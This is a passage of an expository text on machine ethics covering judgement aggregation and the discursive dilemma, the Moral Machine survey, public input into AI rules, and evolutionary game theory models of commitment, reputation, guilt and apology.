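The obvious way to pool judgements is to take a majority vote on each question. Suppose a town appoints a panel of three to decide whether driverless cars should slow to 20 km/h on the high street, where many people cross illegally. The panel agrees that cars should slow down if and only if two things are true: the town owes people who cross illegally as much protection as anyone else, and slowing down would protect them.

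| | Owes equal protection? | Would slowing protect them? | Should cars slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each member of the panel is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A logic program given all the majority's verdicts would derive a contradiction, as would one given Chisholm's four sentences about Jones.

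Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts, where judges have to decide, for instance, whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general version the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They would do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each premise.

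The panel could vote only on the premises, which would slow the cars down, or only on the conclusion, which would leave their speed unchanged. This matters for any machine that learns from a group, because the same people, answering sincerely, might give it opposite instructions depending on whether its designers ask for principles or for verdicts on cases.

### The impossibility theorem

A better voting method would not solve the problem. List and Pettit consider any group of two or more people who must judge whether each of two independent statements is true, and whether both are. They assume each person's judgements are rational, and they set six conditions for the method and its results.

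| Demand | What it requires | What giving it up costs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for every combination of rational individual judgements | The method fails whenever people disagree in the wrong way |
| Anonymity | Only the number of people who hold a view matters, not who they are | Some people have more say than others |
| Systematicity | The method treats every statement in the same way | The group must agree on which statements come first |
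| Completeness | For every statement, the group accepts it or its negation | The group has no view on some questions |
| Consistency | The group never accepts a statement and its negation | The group contradicts itself |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from its views | The group ignores the consequences of its own views |

No method can meet all six, as the panel shows. Two people accept the first premise, two accept the second, and two accept that cars should not slow down. Under anonymity and systematicity, statements with equal support must get the same result, so the group has to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the premises imply that cars should slow down, which contradicts the third statement. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that cars should slow down, but that implies both premises, which the group has not accepted.

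List and Pettit extend the proof to larger odd groups by adding people in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. In an even group, the conclusion and its negation can have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither. The theorem means that every method will break at least one of the demands for some combination of opinions, not that groups always contradict themselves.

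Universal domain is the easiest demand to give up if discussion can bring people's views into line. When an odd number of people each hold consistent views, majority voting gives consistent results if they can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The person in the middle then always agrees with the majority, so the group's views match that person's. Ana, Ben and Carla can't form such a row, and more discussion wouldn't necessarily help.

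Giving up anonymity means letting one person, or a few, decide. Company directors often have this power in practice. The group can limit it to cases where the votes clash and allow appeals.

Giving up systematicity usually means voting on the premises and deducing the rest. But people may disagree about which judgements should be the premises. Carla might be more certain that cars needn't slow down than of any principle about what the town owes people. In reflective equilibrium, a firm judgement about a case can overturn a principle. A group that always reasons from premises to conclusions can't revise its principles this way.

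A group can give up completeness by accepting only what a large majority supports. With three statements to vote on, requiring more than two thirds support guarantees consistency. If three statements each have that much support, fewer than a third of the people reject any one of them, so at least one person accepts all three. Since that person is consistent, the set is too. But no answer has more than two thirds support on the town's panel, so the group has no view on anything, even though a speed must still be chosen for a car on the high street. List and Pettit regard giving up consistency or deductive closure as worse, because such a group could hardly use its views to guide its actions.

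### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the best-known attempt to find out what the public wants from driverless cars, collected only verdicts. Its website showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and would kill a different group either way. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The groups differed in up to nine respects, including number, age, sex, fitness, social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The site opened in June 2016 and eventually recorded 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

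The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves, and none of the characteristics they reported, such as sex, income or religion, reversed any of the nine preferences.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were. Three clusters emerged:

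- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also cared less about sparing humans over pets and more about sparing women and fit people. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A worldwide average might therefore not match the views of any region.

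The imaginary town's conflict between its survey and its charter has a real counterpart. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed a rule against any distinction based on personal features such as age, which clashes with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues think policymakers should know what the public wants, though they don't conclude that the commission was wrong. One of their reasons is that people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they dislike, whether or not their preferences are right.

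### Turning votes into decisions

Several of the same researchers went further and used the data to choose for the car. The system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) drew on about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million people. It was meant only for emergencies in which every technical way out had failed and the law gave no answer. It works in four steps:

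1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes.
2. From these comparisons, a program estimates how much weight the voter gives to each of 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
3. The program averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, the car multiplies each feature of an outcome by its average weight, adds up the results, and picks the outcome with the highest score.

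The averaging happens in advance because a car with failed brakes has no time to consult a million models. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this is not a problem with a single averaged model. Any rule that treats voters alike and options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, would accept the option with the highest score.

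However, averaging can select an outcome that most voters like less. Suppose two voters score outcome A one point above outcome B, while a third scores B three points above A. Two of the three prefer A, but B's average score is a third of a point higher, so the car chooses B. This seems to have been rare in practice. The averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

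Those figures measure how little the averaging loses, not whether the decisions were right or even whether the models matched the voters. Each person made only about 14 comparisons, very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with just ten features, the method found the correct winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100.

The system avoids the discursive dilemma because it doesn't collect people's reasons, so there are no premises for the verdict to contradict. But the only explanation available for a verdict is the system's weights, and these can't represent a veto like the one in MedEthEx.

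### Public input into the rules of AI systems

Developers of language models now face the same problem over a much wider range of questions. In 2023 Collective Constitutional AI, a project involving Anthropic, let members of the public suggest and vote on principles for a model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the result as a step towards more democratic AI.

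*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process had no formal guarantees and did not use established results about voting. It suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, with values as the candidates. This could help minorities, since some ways of electing a committee guarantee seats to any large enough group. But a constitution that includes something from every group may contain principles that conflict.

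OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started instead from people's judgements of particular answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's views, because the reasoning model had already learned from data about human preferences and may have relied on them when the Spec was vague.

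OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. Asking them matters because of the discursive dilemma. Ana, Ben and Carla's majority verdict is that cars should not slow down, but anyone who inferred that the panel thinks the town owes less protection to people who cross illegally would be wrong about most of its members.

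Here the public advises, and OpenAI decides which changes to make. The company is less willing to change the highest-ranking rules in its Model Spec. In Gilbert's terms, people who rank answers for a study haven't expressed readiness to be bound by the outcome, so the Model Spec is OpenAI's commitment and not theirs.

### Should votes settle moral questions?

People may vote without thinking in all these projects. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that Moral Machine users may have been poorly informed or hasty, but expect much of the noise to cancel out when the program averages over everyone. Averaging can cancel out random mistakes, but not prejudices that many voters share, such as the Moral Machine users' tendency to spare executives over homeless people.

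More thoughtful voters might make better judgements. Some of the same researchers later applied the method to a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom made up to 100 comparisons. Models of these voters predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy, which suggests that they answered consistently. But consistent voters can still be unfair. A minority that makes up 5% of the voters also has only about 5% of the influence, even on questions that affect only that minority.

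The result also depends on who votes, and projects that pool opinions from around the world can still leave many people out. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part and needed internet access. One country supplied 448,125 of them and another only 101, so a system that gives every visitor equal weight will mostly reflect the countries where the site was popular. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English.

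A deeper objection is that a preference is not a moral judgement. Someone who clicks on an outcome may be expressing a considered view, a dislike or a wish to see what happens next. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that testing a machine against this data substitutes a survey for moral facts. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that calling a system's decisions credible, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, doesn't make them ethical. It also notes that the Moral Machine left out race and ethnicity. The record is therefore incomplete if the aim was to record what people value. If the designers left race out because it should not decide who lives, they made an ethical choice that did not come from the votes.

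Defenders of voting can reply that somebody has to set the rules and deal with disagreement about them. A carmaker that leaves the matter to its engineers relies on the opinions of a much smaller group. A committee of ethicists will disagree too, and List and Pettit's theorem applies to it as well as to the town.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks experts can avoid the problem of pooling, but it doesn't show that the rules should follow whatever most people click on. The town could ask residents for their reasons, give them time to discuss the question, or require a large majority before its cars may treat some people worse than others. It could also exclude some questions from the vote. If it forbids its cars to consider age, presumably because a person's age shouldn't decide whether a car stops for them, that reason would be just as good if the survey had found the opposite.

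## How norms of cooperation evolve: game theory and prior commitment

Drivers in the imaginary town learned from each other to stop for no one, and nobody voted for this norm. Evolutionary game theory models this kind of learning.

### Imitation, mutation and shares of time

Most of the models below have 100 players. Each player has a strategy for some game, such as the donation game, where a cooperator pays c to give the other player b. Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and a player's fitness is its average payoff from these meetings. From time to time a random player, A, compares itself with another, B, and copies B's strategy with a probability that follows the Fermi rule:

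```
probability that A copies B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (B's payoff − A's payoff)))
```

The selection strength, β, determines how much payoffs affect the decision to copy. If B earns 1 more than A, the probability that A copies B is 50% when β is 0, 52.5% when β is 0.1, 73% when β is 1, and almost 100% when β is 10. Many of the studies below set β at 0.1, so chance plays a large part in each decision, and a player can even copy someone who earns less.

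If players only imitate each other, they all eventually end up with the same strategy. The models therefore include mutation, in which a player occasionally switches to a random strategy. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population never contains more than two strategies at once. This simplifies the mathematics, because researchers only need to calculate, for each pair of strategies, the probability that a single mutant using one takes over a population using the other. In a population of 100, a mutant that does neither better nor worse than the rest takes over 1% of the time. These probabilities determine the share of time that the whole population spends using each strategy in the long run, regardless of where it started.

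In such a model, a norm of cooperation emerges if the population spends most of its time in states where everyone cooperates. The word "norm" here describes only how common cooperation is, and no player thinks it ought to cooperate. Whether evolved cooperation counts as morality is a separate question.

The donation game on its own does not produce a norm of cooperation. With b = 4, c = 1 and β = 0.1, a single defector takes over a population of cooperators about 10% of the time, but a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors only about three times in a million. The population therefore defects more than 99.9% of the time.

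### Asking for an agreement first

People often deal with this problem by making an agreement before they start. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, model this with players who meet only once, so that nobody can build up trust or retaliate later. Arranging an agreement costs ε, which might stand for a lawyer's fee. Anyone who accepts the agreement and then defects must pay compensation, δ, to the player who proposed it. There are five strategies:

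- **Proposers** offer an agreement, cooperate if the partner accepts, and refuse to play if the partner declines.
- **Pure cooperators** accept any agreement and always cooperate, but never propose one.
- **Defectors** decline every agreement and always defect.
- **Fake committers** accept agreements and then defect.
- **Commitment free-riders** accept agreements and keep them, but defect when nobody has proposed one.

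Han and colleagues left out other combinations, such as players who propose an agreement and then break it, because at least one of these five always does better.

The table shows the payoffs when a proposer meets each kind of partner, with b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.25. When two proposers meet, only one needs to pay for the agreement, so each pays half the cost on average.

| Partner | Proposer earns | Partner earns |
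|---|---|---|
| Proposer | b − c − ε/2 = 2.875 | 2.875 |
| Pure cooperator | b − c − ε = 2.75 | b − c = 3 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | δ − c − ε = δ − 1.25 | b − δ = 4 − δ |
| Free-rider | b − c − ε = 2.75 | b − c = 3 |

When neither player is a proposer, they play the ordinary donation game, and defectors, fake committers and free-riders all defect.

If the compensation is only 0.5, a fake committer among proposers earns 3.5, while the proposers earn 2.875 from each other, so fake committers can invade. Once they have taken over, a lone proposer loses 0.75 in every meeting and can't easily come back. If the compensation is 4, a fake committer earns nothing from a proposer, and the proposer earns 2.75, the same as from a free-rider who keeps the agreement. In general, fake committers can invade a population of proposers if the compensation δ is less than c + ε/2, which is 1.125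 here.

Raising the compensation does not deter free-riders, because they never break an agreement. A free-rider among proposers earns 3, while the proposers earn 2.875 with each other. The difference is ε/2, a proposer's average share of the cost. But free-riders defect against each other, so their advantage shrinks as they become more common, and the payoffs are equal when the population is about 96% proposers and 4% free-riders.

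With 100 players and β = 0.1, the formulas of Han and colleagues give these shares of time, rounded to the nearest percent:

| Everyone is a | Compensation 0.5 | Compensation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 16% | 80% |
| Pure cooperator | 1% | 5% |
| Defector | 13% | 9% |
| Fake committer | 66% | 2% |
| Free-rider | 4% | 3% |

Even with high compensation, proposers do not dominate the population forever. Pure cooperators earn slightly more than proposers because they never pay for an agreement. A single pure cooperator in a population of proposers takes over about 2% of the time, twice as often as expected by chance. Once the proposers are gone, any kind of defector can exploit the pure cooperators, and the population defects until proposers return.

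### How much the agreement may cost

Han and colleagues also derive general conditions for proposers to do well. They ask when a single proposer is more likely to take over a population of another strategy than the reverse, which game theorists call risk dominance. In a large population, proposers are risk-dominant against defectors, fake committers and free-riders if

```
ε < 2(b − c)/3    and    δ > c + 3ε/4
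```

With b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.25, the arrangement cost must be below 2 and the compensation above about 1.19. Once compensation is well above its threshold, raising it further makes little difference. Han and Pereira infer in their survey of this work, *Evolutionary Machine Ethics Synopsis*, that contracts don't need extreme penalties for small matters. The inference is sensible, but the model can't show the main harm of extreme penalties, because none of its players breaks an agreement by accident.

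The arrangement cost matters more. In the paper's example, b is 2, c is 1 and compensation is 4. Free-riders become the most common strategy once the arrangement cost passes about 0.67, followed by defectors. The later *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments* (Han, 2016) uses b = 4 and c = 1, with an arrangement cost of 1 and compensation of 3. Proposers then make up the population 53% of the time, pure cooperators 10% and the three defecting strategies together 37%.

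Proposers can bear higher costs if they insist that partners pay half. The conditions then become ε < 2(b − c) and δ > c + ε/4. At the upper limit of ε, the agreement would use up everything the two partners gain from cooperating, so this limit shows how much cost the strategy can survive, not how much is worth paying.

All these results assume that fake committers can be made to pay compensation. If enforcement succeeds only some of the time, the expected compensation is δ multiplied by the probability of payment, and this figure must meet the same conditions. With compensation of 4, enforcement would have to succeed about 30% of the time. That is a modest requirement, but a society without courts or an equivalent might not meet it. The model therefore explains how cooperation can spread where agreements are already enforceable, but not how they became enforceable.

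### Paying before the partner has answered

Proposers and free-riders each do better when the other is common, so they can coexist for a very long time. A method that assumes mutations are very rare tracks only uniform populations, so it can't represent this coexistence. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, used a method that allows mixed populations and found that the most important mixture in one-off games was of proposers and free-riders.

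Whether the free-riders help cooperation depends on when the proposer pays. In the original model, the proposer pays only if the partner accepts. Free-riders then slightly reduce cooperation, and proposers keep defectors out without them. But a proposer may have to spend money or time before knowing the partner's answer. A lone proposer among defectors then loses ε in every meeting, and when Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed the free-riders, defectors took over.

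The payoffs suggest that free-riders help because they earn the same as defectors when nobody proposes agreements. Their numbers can therefore drift upwards by chance, giving a proposer who arrives later some willing partners. With b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.25, the proposer breaks even if about 8% of the others are free-riders. Free-riders thus seem parasitic in one version of the model but are necessary for cooperation in another that differs only in the timing of a payment.

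### Predicting what a partner will do

People often trust close friends or a familiar shop without a contract because they are confident of how the other will behave. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, Han, Santos and colleagues (2015) add a strategy that first predicts whether its partner intends to cooperate. If its confidence is above a threshold, it cooperates with an expected cooperator and defects against an expected defector. Otherwise, it proposes an agreement.

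A threshold of 1 means always proposing an agreement, and a threshold of 0 means always relying on the prediction. An intermediate threshold worked best. The strategy helped most when agreements were expensive or compensation was low, which are the conditions where ordinary proposers do badly. The best threshold fell as cooperation became more valuable and predictions more accurate, but it hardly depended on the amount of compensation. If players trusted predictions more than their accuracy justified, free-riders took over again.

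The model draws a confidence level at random and makes the chance of correctly predicting an intention proportional to it, but includes no method for recognising intentions. It therefore shows how useful accurate predictions would be, but not whether anyone could make them about a stranger in a single meeting. Predictions should be easier when players meet repeatedly. Han and Pereira report that in repeated games, players who infer intentions from past moves do better than those using well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

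Han and Pereira connect these results to the doctrines of double and triple effect, which also depend on intention, and conclude that designers should build moral machines that recognise intentions. The connection is weak, because in these games knowing an intention means knowing whether the partner will cooperate or defect next. To apply double effect, a machine would have to know whether the partner meant a harm as a means or only foresaw it.

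### Punishment, and punishment of the wrong people

Players could also punish defectors afterwards instead of arranging an agreement beforehand. In models of costly punishment, the punisher gives up a small amount to make the other player lose a larger one. Han and colleagues found that when the cost to the punisher was about 0.05, a punishment had to take about 14 from the defector to produce as much cooperation as agreements with the same arrangement cost. That is a severe punishment, since the benefit of cooperation in that example was only 2. But punishment worked better than commitment when both cost more, because it also penalizes the free-riders who benefit from costly agreements.

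The two methods can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. Han and Lenaerts call them complementary in *The efficient interaction of costly punishment and commitment*, and Han and Pereira report that a strategy using each with some probability can do better than either alone.

Another problem with punishment is that defectors can use it too. Experiments in several countries have found that some people punish cooperators, which is called antisocial punishment. Han put both kinds of punisher into one population and compared three cases. The middle column of the table uses b = 4 and c = 1, with costs of 1 for punishing or proposing and losses of 3 for the player who has to pay. The last column averages the results over 10,000 randomly drawn sets of parameters.

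| Available to players | Time spent cooperating | Average over random parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment only | 1% | 8% |
| Commitment only | 63% | 41% |
| Both | 81% | 65% |

When prior agreements and punishment were both available, the most common strategy was to cooperate and punish defectors, which prevailed 66% of the time. The share for proposing agreements fell to 12%, yet cooperation depended on the proposers. A few punishers can't spread among defectors who punish them back. Proposers can spread there because they play only with partners who accept their agreements, and they owe nothing under an agreement they haven't broken. Once proposers have taken over, cooperative punishers replace them, since they cooperate with each other without paying for agreements.

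The results for randomly drawn parameters give some idea of how robust this is. Cooperation took up more than half the time in 75% of the parameter sets when both commitment and punishment were available, in 45% with commitment only, and in none with punishment only. These percentages depend on the ranges Han chose, with benefits from 2 to 6 and costs of punishing and proposing from 0 to 3, so they aren't estimates of how often real societies would cooperate. The ranking of the three cases is more informative than the percentages. For the b = 4 game, Han also found that cooperative punishers remained dominant as selection grew stronger.

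### Groups and people who won't commit

Many moral problems involve more than two people. The standard model of such problems is the public goods game, in which each member of a group of N decides whether to contribute c. The total is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. Suppose five people can each contribute 1, and r is 3. If everyone contributes, each gains 2. If one person holds back, that person gains 2.4 and the others gain 1.4. Contributing costs 1 and returns only 0.6 to the contributor, so each person does better by keeping the money.

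*Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2014) compares two ways to respond when some members of a group refuse to commit to an agreement. Avoiders call off the project unless everyone commits. Restricters go ahead, but give up some of their own payoff to reduce the share that non-committers receive. For example, if one family refuses to help build a village well, the other villagers could abandon the project, or build the well and put a lock on the pump to limit that family's use.

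Avoiding non-committers is always better if restriction has no effect on them, but restriction is better if it can exclude them completely and doesn't cost too much. With r = 3, c = 1 and an arrangement cost of 0.25, the paper's formula gives a limit on the cost of restriction of about 3.3 in groups of five and 5.9 in groups of ten. Larger groups make restriction more favourable because more proposers can share its cost and because one refusal is enough to stop the avoiders' project.

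The effect of group size on avoiders is less clear. Han and colleagues write that avoiders can tolerate higher arrangement costs in larger groups. But under their own condition, with r fixed at 3, the highest tolerable cost falls from 0.88 in groups of five to 0.68 in groups of ten. The claim would hold only if r grew with the group.

Restriction also isn't available for every public good. A village can lock a pump, but it can't stop one family from breathing cleaner air.

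Laboratory experiments offer some support for the model. In one, groups that could make binding agreements contributed a lot, while those whose agreements were not binding contributed little. In another, people who committed had to leave a deposit, and contributions were high when the deposit was large enough. However, Han and colleagues point out that arranging an agreement cost nothing in either experiment. The experiments therefore support the prediction about compensation but don't test the one about arrangement costs, which matter most in the model.

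A group may also go ahead once a minimum number of its members, rather than all, have committed. According to Han and Pereira, the best minimum is higher when the temptation to defect is stronger or agreements cost more. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) examines players who interact only with their neighbours. With no rewards or penalties for keeping agreements, only players who refuse to commit survived when the minimum was below three, and only players who commit survived when it was above three. Many of these committed players then defected, so the rate of commitment is a poor measure of cooperation.

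### Leaving the arrangements to an institution

Free-riders gain from agreements because somebody else pays to arrange them. This advantage disappears if a central institution arranges the agreement and charges every member who commits. Han and Pereira report that central arrangement leads to more cooperation than arrangement by individual proposers, provided the institution requires a high enough level of participation. In their model, the institution either costs nothing to run or benefits from the cooperation it organises. They don't consider an institution that keeps the fees and neglects its work, a possibility that would weaken the case for central arrangement.

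Institutions can also help people who need to coordinate. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) extends the proposer model to choices between technologies, where players do best by choosing different technologies but one has a higher payoff. The players agree beforehand who gets the better option and how to compensate whoever takes the worse one. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), a third party arranges these agreements for a fee.

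An institution faces a harder problem when people are free to leave. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models two players who each decide whether to accept an agreement and then choose to cooperate, defect or exit. If either exits, both receive a fixed payoff that is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. Agreements cost something to maintain, but nobody pays compensation for breaking one.

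The option to exit made players slightly more willing to accept agreements, but they rarely cooperated afterwards. When agreements had even a small cost, cooperation fell to almost nothing and most players left. Players can easily accept an agreement they are free to leave, and those who stay still get a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating.

Song and Han then introduced an institution that rewards people who keep their agreements. Under a strict rule, only committed players who cooperate receive the reward. Under a flexible rule, committed players who exit also receive it. The strict rule produced more cooperation, because the flexible one attracted players who committed, left at once and collected the reward, especially as the payoff for exit rose. However, when exit had a high payoff and the budget for rewards was small, the flexible rule could leave the population better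 off overall, because leaving was then a good outcome and the strict rule discouraged it.

When the payoff for exit was 0.1, the strict rule needed a reward of about 0.75 to shift the population from defection to cooperation. The cost of cooperating in this game is 1, so the institution's reward offset three quarters of it. It is not surprising that people cooperate on those terms. An institution that can't offer so large a reward would need another way to enforce agreements.

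### Reputation instead of compensation

People kept promises before there were courts, and they still keep small ones that no court would enforce, such as a promise to meet for coffee. Krellner and Han show that reputation can replace compensation. In their model, two players make an agreement only if each considers the other trustworthy. Everyone else thinks well of a player they see cooperate under an agreement and badly of one they see defect under it, but ignores what players do when there is no agreement.

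That last rule solves a problem in earlier models of reputation. Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is a cheat, while Carla thinks he is honest. Carla will think badly of Ana, others may disagree with Carla, and reputations become unreliable. In Krellner and Han's model, Ana declines to make an agreement with Ben, and nobody judges her for it.

The most successful strategy was to make agreements only with trusted partners and to cooperate only under an agreement. In the standard setting, players cooperated more than 70% of the time in almost all cases where the net benefit of cooperation (the benefit b minus the cost c) exceeded the cost of making an agreement. With b = 4 and c = 1, making an agreement would have to cost each player less than 3.

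Surprisingly, cooperation declined when the benefit became very large. Observers sometimes misread actions, so careful players occasionally refuse an honest partner. They lose more from these refusals as the benefit grows, and naive players who make agreements with everyone start to do better. Fake committers then exploit the naive players. At high benefits, cooperation was considerably lower when observers misread 5% of actions instead of 1%. Cooperation also fell when selection was weak or mutation was rare, though it never disappeared.

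Krellner and Han still assume that everyone knows, without error, whether two players had an agreement. This is plausible for a wedding in a village but less so for a private deal in a city. Han had earlier presented commitments as useful partly because they don't require people to observe each other, which is difficult in large populations, but they do require observers when compensation is no longer guaranteed.

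It is hard to say which method works better, because the studies use different settings. Krellner and Han use a standard selection strength of 1, ten times Song and Han's, and mutations frequent enough for several strategies to coexist. A fair comparison would put courts, rewards and reputations into the same population at the same cost.

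## Guilt, apology and forgiveness as strategies

In the models so far, cheats stop cheating only when somebody else collects compensation from them, punishes them or refuses to deal with them. People also punish themselves. Someone who has told a lie may feel guilty even if nobody finds out, and may confess, make amends or resolve not to lie again. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that guilt evolved because it makes defection less attractive. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) cites an experiment that fits this idea, in which uncooperative players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma began to cooperate more after researchers made them feel guilty.

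### A counter, a threshold and a cost

To put guilt into a game, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, reduced it to three numbers:

- **The guilt level, g**, starts at 0 and rises by 1 each time the agent does something it considers wrong.
- **The threshold, G**, is the level at which the agent can act to relieve its guilt.
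- **The guilt cost, γ**, is what the agent pays to lower g by 1, either by apologising to the victim or by punishing itself.

Cimpeanu and colleagues use a simplified version with only self-punishment. An agent's threshold is either infinite, so that it never feels guilty, or 0, so that a single defection makes it feel guilty. The counter hardly matters in this version because no agent builds up several wrongs before feeling guilty.

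Agents that can feel guilty differ in two further ways. Some reform after feeling guilty, while others go on defecting and paying. And some are "social", which means that they feel guilty only if their partner does too. Social agents pay an extra cost for finding out what the partner feels. This gives six strategies:

| Strategy | Feels guilty | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | never | always cooperates |
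| Defector | never | always defects |
| Non-social, unreformed | after defecting | keeps defecting |
| Non-social reformer | after defecting | then cooperates |
| Social, unreformed | after defecting, if the partner feels guilty too | keeps defecting |
| Social reformer | after defecting, if the partner feels guilty too | then cooperates |

The model has no accidental defections, so all four guilt-prone strategies start by defecting deliberately. A guilt-prone agent that never defected would behave exactly like a cooperator.

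Suppose two players meet for ten rounds of the donation game, with b = 2, c = 1 and a guilt cost of 1. If a non-social reformer meets a defector, both defect in the first round and get nothing, and the reformer loses 1 to guilt. The reformer then cooperates in the other nine rounds, losing 1 each time and receiving nothing back. It ends with −10, while the defector gains 2 in each of those nine rounds and ends with 18. If two reformers meet, each loses 1 to guilt in the first round and gains 1 in each of the other nine, so each ends with 8.

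Two social reformers also earn 8 each, minus the social cost, which is deducted once. But when a social reformer meets a defector, it finds no guilt in its partner, feels none itself and keeps defecting. It loses only the social cost each round. If that cost is 0.1, the social reformer loses 1 in total instead of 10, and the defector gains nothing.

### Where guilt survives

Guilt must be strong enough to make reform worthwhile. At a guilt cost of only 0.5, a non-social player who never reforms can take 18 from a reformer and lose 5 to guilt, leaving 13. Two reformers earn only 8.5 each, so feeling guilty without reforming is the better strategy. At a guilt cost of 1, the unreformed player and the reformers all earn 8. In general, social reformers have the advantage over unreformed non-social players only if the guilt cost exceeds the cost of cooperating, c.

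Social reformers must also beat defectors. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, Cimpeanu and colleagues find that they have the advantage in a game of Ω rounds if

```
guilt cost + (Ω + 1) × social cost < (Ω − 1) × (b − c)
```

In the ten-round example, the social cost must therefore be below about 0.73.

Social guilt can still be displaced when these conditions are met. Non-social reformers do slightly better than social ones because they avoid the social cost. Defectors then exploit the non-social reformers, and social reformers can in turn replace the defectors. In simulations with 100 players, where any two could meet and players copied each other by the Fermi rule with β = 1, non-social guilt did not evolve, and social guilt was most common when the social cost was small and the guilt cost was close to c. Higher guilt costs reduced cooperation because they gave unconditional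 cooperators an advantage over reformers, and defectors then exploited the cooperators.

Real people deal mostly with those they know, so Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed the players in networks, where they met and copied only their neighbours. Each player had four neighbours in a square lattice and an average of four in a scale-free network, where a few hubs had many more.

| Population | Social guilt | Non-social guilt |
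|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, 100 players | Survives if the social cost is small | Dies out |
| Lattice, 900 players | With b = 2 and a social cost of 0 or 0.1, dominates at guilt costs from about 1 to 8. With b = 4, dominates only at high guilt costs | Can survive at intermediate guilt costs when the social cost is 0.1, 0.5 or 1 |
| Scale-free, 1,000 players | With b = 2, similar to the lattice. Can thrive at very high guilt costs if the social cost is low | With b = 4, common across the range of costs |

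A guilt cost between 1 and 8 makes sense given the payoffs. Below 1, reform brings no net gain. Two social reformers with no social cost earn 9 minus the guilt cost over ten rounds, so at a guilt cost of 9 they would earn nothing.

Networks help because players with similar strategies form clusters. A non-social reformer surrounded by other reformers and cooperators earns enough from them to survive an occasional neighbouring defector. However, networks also protect players who cooperate without guilt. On the lattice with b = 4, unconditional cooperators dominated over a wide range of costs, so guilt doesn't explain all the extra cooperation.

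*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that the results could help designers decide where in a network to put agents capable of guilt. That goes beyond the evidence, because the simulations assigned the starting strategies at random and never compared placements.

### Revenge, and what an apology has to cost

Unlike self-punishment, an apology can compensate the victim. In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (2013), Han and colleagues modelled players who sometimes defect by mistake and can compensate their partner. According to Han and Pereira's summary of the results, a population of apologisers can maintain perfect cooperation, but fake apologisers, who accept compensation and never offer any, can destroy it. Apology led to much more cooperation when players had first made an agreement. Players also offered more compensation under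 agreements, because larger offers are better at exposing fakes.

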